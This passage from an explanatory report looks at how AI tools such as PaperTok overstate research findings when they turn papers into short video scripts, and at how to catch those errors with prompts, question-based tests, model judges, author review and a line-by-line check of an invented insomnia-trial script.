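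The team then added instructions to the prompt to state the conditions behind each result, point out disagreements between sources, avoid merging separate findings into a stronger one, and avoid conclusive language that the sources didn't clearly support. Separately, the team gave the model the full text of the documents it had cited. The table shows the share of conclusions that scored 3 or higher.

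| What the model had | GPT Luna 5.6 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

Instructions alone did little to make Luna's scripts more faithful, probably because a model can't include a caveat it hasn't read. When the models searched the web, Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited, and Sonnet opened 2%.

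PaperTok already gives its model the whole PDF, so the last two rows are the relevant comparison. In those rows, the instructions cut the share of overstated conclusions by about half. They hardly changed the length of the reports, which is encouraging for scripts. But reports based on full documents were 20–60% longer than the originals, and a script doesn't have that much room for conditions. Even with the full document and the instructions, one in eight of Luna's conclusions and one in four of Sonnet's still overstated the evidence.

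A tool could also make the model attach a passage from the paper to every line. *TracSum* (2025) describes medical summaries in which each sentence points to the source sentences behind it. The summaries cover seven aspects that clinical articles commonly report. When the comparison group has a fixed slot, a missing comparison is easier to notice than it would be in a lively script. Viewers would never see the attached passages, but whoever checks the script could use them to find the source of each line.

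### Tests based on questions

Automatic checks are attractive because reading papers takes time. Many of these checks rely on questions, and an invented trial can show how they work. Researchers randomly give 300 people over 60 with insomnia either a six-week online sleep course or a leaflet of sleep tips. At the end, the course group takes an average of 32 minutes to fall asleep and the leaflet group takes 41. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from two to 16 minutes. The researchers conclude that the course may help older people with insomnia fall asleep sooner.

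A test of coverage, meaning how much of a paper a summary gets across, has these steps:

1. A model reads the paper and writes questions with known answers, such as "What did the comparison group get?" (a leaflet).
2. Another model answers the questions using only the script.
3. A program compares the answers with the key and reports the share that are correct.

Zhu and colleagues used a four-option multiple-choice version to test videos of conference talks. They gave the videos to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which answered questions on details and general understanding. PaperTalker is the team's own system, and Wan2.2 is a general video generator.

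| Video | Average length | Details | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made by the paper's authors | 6 min 15 s | 73.8% | 90.8% |
| PaperTalker | 3 min 54 s | 84.2% | 95.1% |
| Wan2.2 | 4 s | 25.1% | 55.1% |

PaperTalker beat the authors on the quiz, yet when ten people ranked a sample of the videos, the authors' own came first.

The bottom row matters most for short scripts. Four seconds is too short to explain a paper, and the score for details matches random guessing. Gemini still got 55% of the understanding questions right, presumably because the correct option was often the most sensible one. A 45-second script could therefore score 60% while teaching its audience very little.

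A quiz about the paper, answered using only the script, would miss many overstatements even if nobody could guess the answers. Suppose the script says, "An online sleep course beats insomnia." A model could use that line to answer "What treatment did the researchers test?" If the options for "Who took part?" were older people with insomnia, teenagers, nurses and athletes, the model would probably get that right too, because only one option mentions insomnia, even though the line doesn't mention age. The script could also claim that the course resets the body clock, which the researchers never measured, and lose no points because no question covers body clocks.

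Writing the questions from the summary works better for catching additions. *PlainQAFact* (You and Guo, 2025) describes a test of this kind for plain-language summaries of medical research. The software picks a key phrase from a summary sentence, such as "body clock", and writes a question that the phrase answers, such as "What does the course reset?" A model then looks for the answer in the paper's abstract. The sentence scores well if that answer is similar in meaning to the key phrase, so the line about the body clock should score badly.

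Good plain-language summaries also contain explanations that aren't in the paper. In 200 human-written summaries, annotators with biomedical training classed 44% of the sentences as added explanations, and about two-thirds of those could not be confirmed directly from the abstract. The software therefore first separates the explanations from the other sentences, then checks them against the abstract, medical textbooks and a clinical reference work.

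You and Guo tried the test on those 200 summaries and 200 falsified copies. It scored 96.4 out of 100, which means a randomly chosen correct summary would outscore a randomly chosen false one about 96% of the time. Random guessing would score 50. But GPT-4o had falsified every sentence in the copies, and a script is more likely to get only a word or two wrong.

The score fell to 66.1 on summaries written by LLMs, where the errors were ones the models happened to make, and the plausible range included 50. You and Guo attribute much of the drop to that set of summaries, which had only 33 false cases and labels that could miss mistakes in simplified sentences. They may be right, but a script checker has to find such errors, and the test has yet to show that it can.

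A lost hedge is even harder to catch this way, because the software builds its questions around key phrases and "may" is unlikely to be one. For example, the answer to "What does the course help people do?" is "fall asleep sooner" whether the script says the course "may help" or "helps".

### Models as judges

Another option is to ask a model whether a line overstates the paper. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) distinguishes overclaiming, which it defines as exaggerated scope, exclusivity or certainty, from making unverifiable claims. A checker that sorts lines into "supported" and "unsupported" has no category for overclaiming.

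In Singha Roy and colleagues' method, one model collects passages that support a claim, and another searches the same documents for passages that limit or contradict it. GPT-5 then selects the smallest repair that would make the claim faithful: no change, an added caveat, a change to a central part of the claim, a much narrower conclusion, or a new conclusion. This would suit scripts well because the writer can see from the verdict what to fix.

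Simpler requests are risky because models can miss overstated claims. *Sci2Pol* (2025), which tests how well models turn papers into policy briefs, reports that models often labeled partly supported or overstated claims as fully supported. *Generics in science communication* found that LLMs rated scientific conclusions, including generics, more highly than laypeople and experts did. A model with that tendency may accept an overstated line such as "An online sleep course beats insomnia."

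The choice of judge matters too, because the same script could pass with one judge and fail with another. Two members of the smoothing team rated 73 conclusions themselves. GPT-5 gave the same score as the first rater 56% of the time, almost as often as the second rater did (58%). Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the first rater 27% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 19%, and both tended to be harsher.

GPT-5 also rated Luna, which comes from the same company as GPT-5, slightly more leniently than the first rater did, and rated the two other systems in that sample more strictly. With so few claims this could be chance, but it is a reason to rely more on each model's improvement in the table above than on the gap between Luna and Sonnet.

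*Blind to the Human Touch* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found clearer biases when nine small models chose between human and AI summaries, each about 100 words long, of news and how-to articles. The models rarely chose the human summary. Smaller models also tended to pick whichever summary came first, and larger ones whichever came last.

*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out that a model may prefer its own text because the text is better, so a preference for AI text isn't necessarily unfair. No single correction for bias in self-ratings would work for every model, because in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated its own summaries and Llama-3.1-70B underrated its own.

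PaperTok has Gemini review scripts that Gemini wrote. A reviewer model from another company would avoid the bias models have toward their own writing, but it might still favor AI text over human text. If a researcher rewrites a line by hand and asks a model which version is better, the model will probably favor the AI's line. She could ask the model to quote the passage in the paper that supports each line, and any passage that qualifies it, then check the script against those quotes.

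### Approval by the author

The paper's author is usually the best person to make that check, since anyone else may have to read the whole paper first. It needn't take long. Researchers took about 20 minutes to make a whole video with PaperTok, including reviewing the script.

Authors have blind spots about their own work, so a colleague who hasn't read the paper could help by listening to the script once and then saying who took part, what the researchers compared and how sure they were. If the answers don't match the paper, the script needs work even if the author thinks every line is fine.

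A paper's author may never hear about a video that someone else makes from it. Two of the researchers who tried PaperTok wanted the tool to notify them so that they could contact the creator about mistakes. Cristobal and colleagues report that participants also suggested inviting authors to review the video and comment on its accuracy and message.

No one appears to have tested this, and much would depend on timing. An author notified before the video is published could prevent an error, but afterward she could only prompt a correction that early viewers may never see. The creator could also ignore her comments. If the tools make videos as cheap to produce as promised, a popular paper's author could receive more notices than she has time to read.

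### The credit screen and the byline

PaperTok ends each video with a silent two-second screen showing the paper's first page, the authors' names and a credit for whoever made the video with PaperTok. All 18 researchers liked this screen. One said it shows "that it's an actual paper, not just some random stuff on Twitter". The same researcher suggested adding the year, and another suggested adding the place of publication.

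Cristobal and colleagues hope the screenshot will show viewers that the source is peer-reviewed and help them find it. Viewers can notice in two seconds that a paper exists, but most would have to pause the video to read its title, and those who leave early won't see the screenshot at all. The first page of an unreviewed paper can look much the same, so it would help to add where the paper was published.

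The byline is meant to make creators stake their reputation on the video's accuracy, but some researchers were uneasy about it. One felt "more like an approver" than a creator, and three preferred wording such as "Compiled by". Another deleted their name because the AI had done the work. Their reluctance is understandable, but without a name on the video, nobody is accountable for its mistakes. "Checked against the paper by" might solve both problems, because it gives the person no credit for the writing and makes clear what they are responsible for.

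The screenshot and name show viewers where a claim came from, but a script can still misreport a real, relevant paper. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) checked the citations in research reports that AI models write from the web. For the 11 commercial models tested, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the specific claim only 39–77% of the time, depending on the model.

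A model did the fact-checking and counted uncertain cases as failures. The method also applies a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, so some failures may be sentences that the citation wasn't meant to cover. A credit screen has the same weakness, since one citation at the end has to cover the whole video.

### Checking a script line by line

The following invented script about the insomnia trial could end with a perfectly correct credit screen:

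> "Still staring at the ceiling at midnight? There's finally a fix. Scientists found that an online sleep course beats insomnia. People who take it fall asleep 22 percent faster. It works by resetting your body clock, so the benefits last. So skip the pills, and sign up tonight."

Anyone with the paper can check each line for the population, comparison, effect size, causation and certainty.

| Line | Result of the check |
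|---|---|
| "Still staring at the ceiling at midnight? There's finally a fix." | The question is harmless because it claims nothing about the trial. "Fix" fails on certainty and effect size, since the course may save people nine minutes. |
| "Scientists found that an online sleep course beats insomnia." | The line drops the age group, the leaflet and the word "may". |
| "People who take it fall asleep 22 percent faster." | Nine minutes out of 41 is 22%, so the number is right. But viewers can't tell how many minutes that is, what the comparison was or who took part. |
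| "It works by resetting your body clock, so the benefits last." | Random assignment supports saying that the course made a difference, but not how. The trial also ended after six weeks. |
| "So skip the pills, and sign up tonight." | The trial didn't compare the course with pills, and the paper gives no such advice. |

The last line is the most dangerous, because it could lead someone to stop taking a prescribed medicine. A quiz based on the paper would probably miss it, because no question would mention pills.

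The script is 48 words long, and so is this corrected version:

> "Still staring at the ceiling at midnight? Researchers randomly gave 300 people over 60 with insomnia either an online sleep course or a leaflet. The course group fell asleep about nine minutes sooner. The course may help, but the researchers didn't check whether the benefit lasts beyond six weeks."

The script uses six words for the population ("300 people over 60 with insomnia"), four for the comparison ("either" and "or a leaflet"), one for the random assignment and 15 for the final sentence, on certainty. These 26 words make up just over half the script. Room for most of them came from cutting 23 words about the promise of a fix, the body clock, the lasting benefits and the advice, which had no support in the trial. Giving the effect size as "about nine minutes" instead of "22 percent" adds only one word.

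The corrected script still omits a possible source of bias. If the participants timed their own sleep and knew which treatment they had received, some of the nine minutes could come from their expectations. The word "may" allows for this but doesn't explain it. Adding "People timed their own sleep, so hope may have helped" would explain it in ten words.
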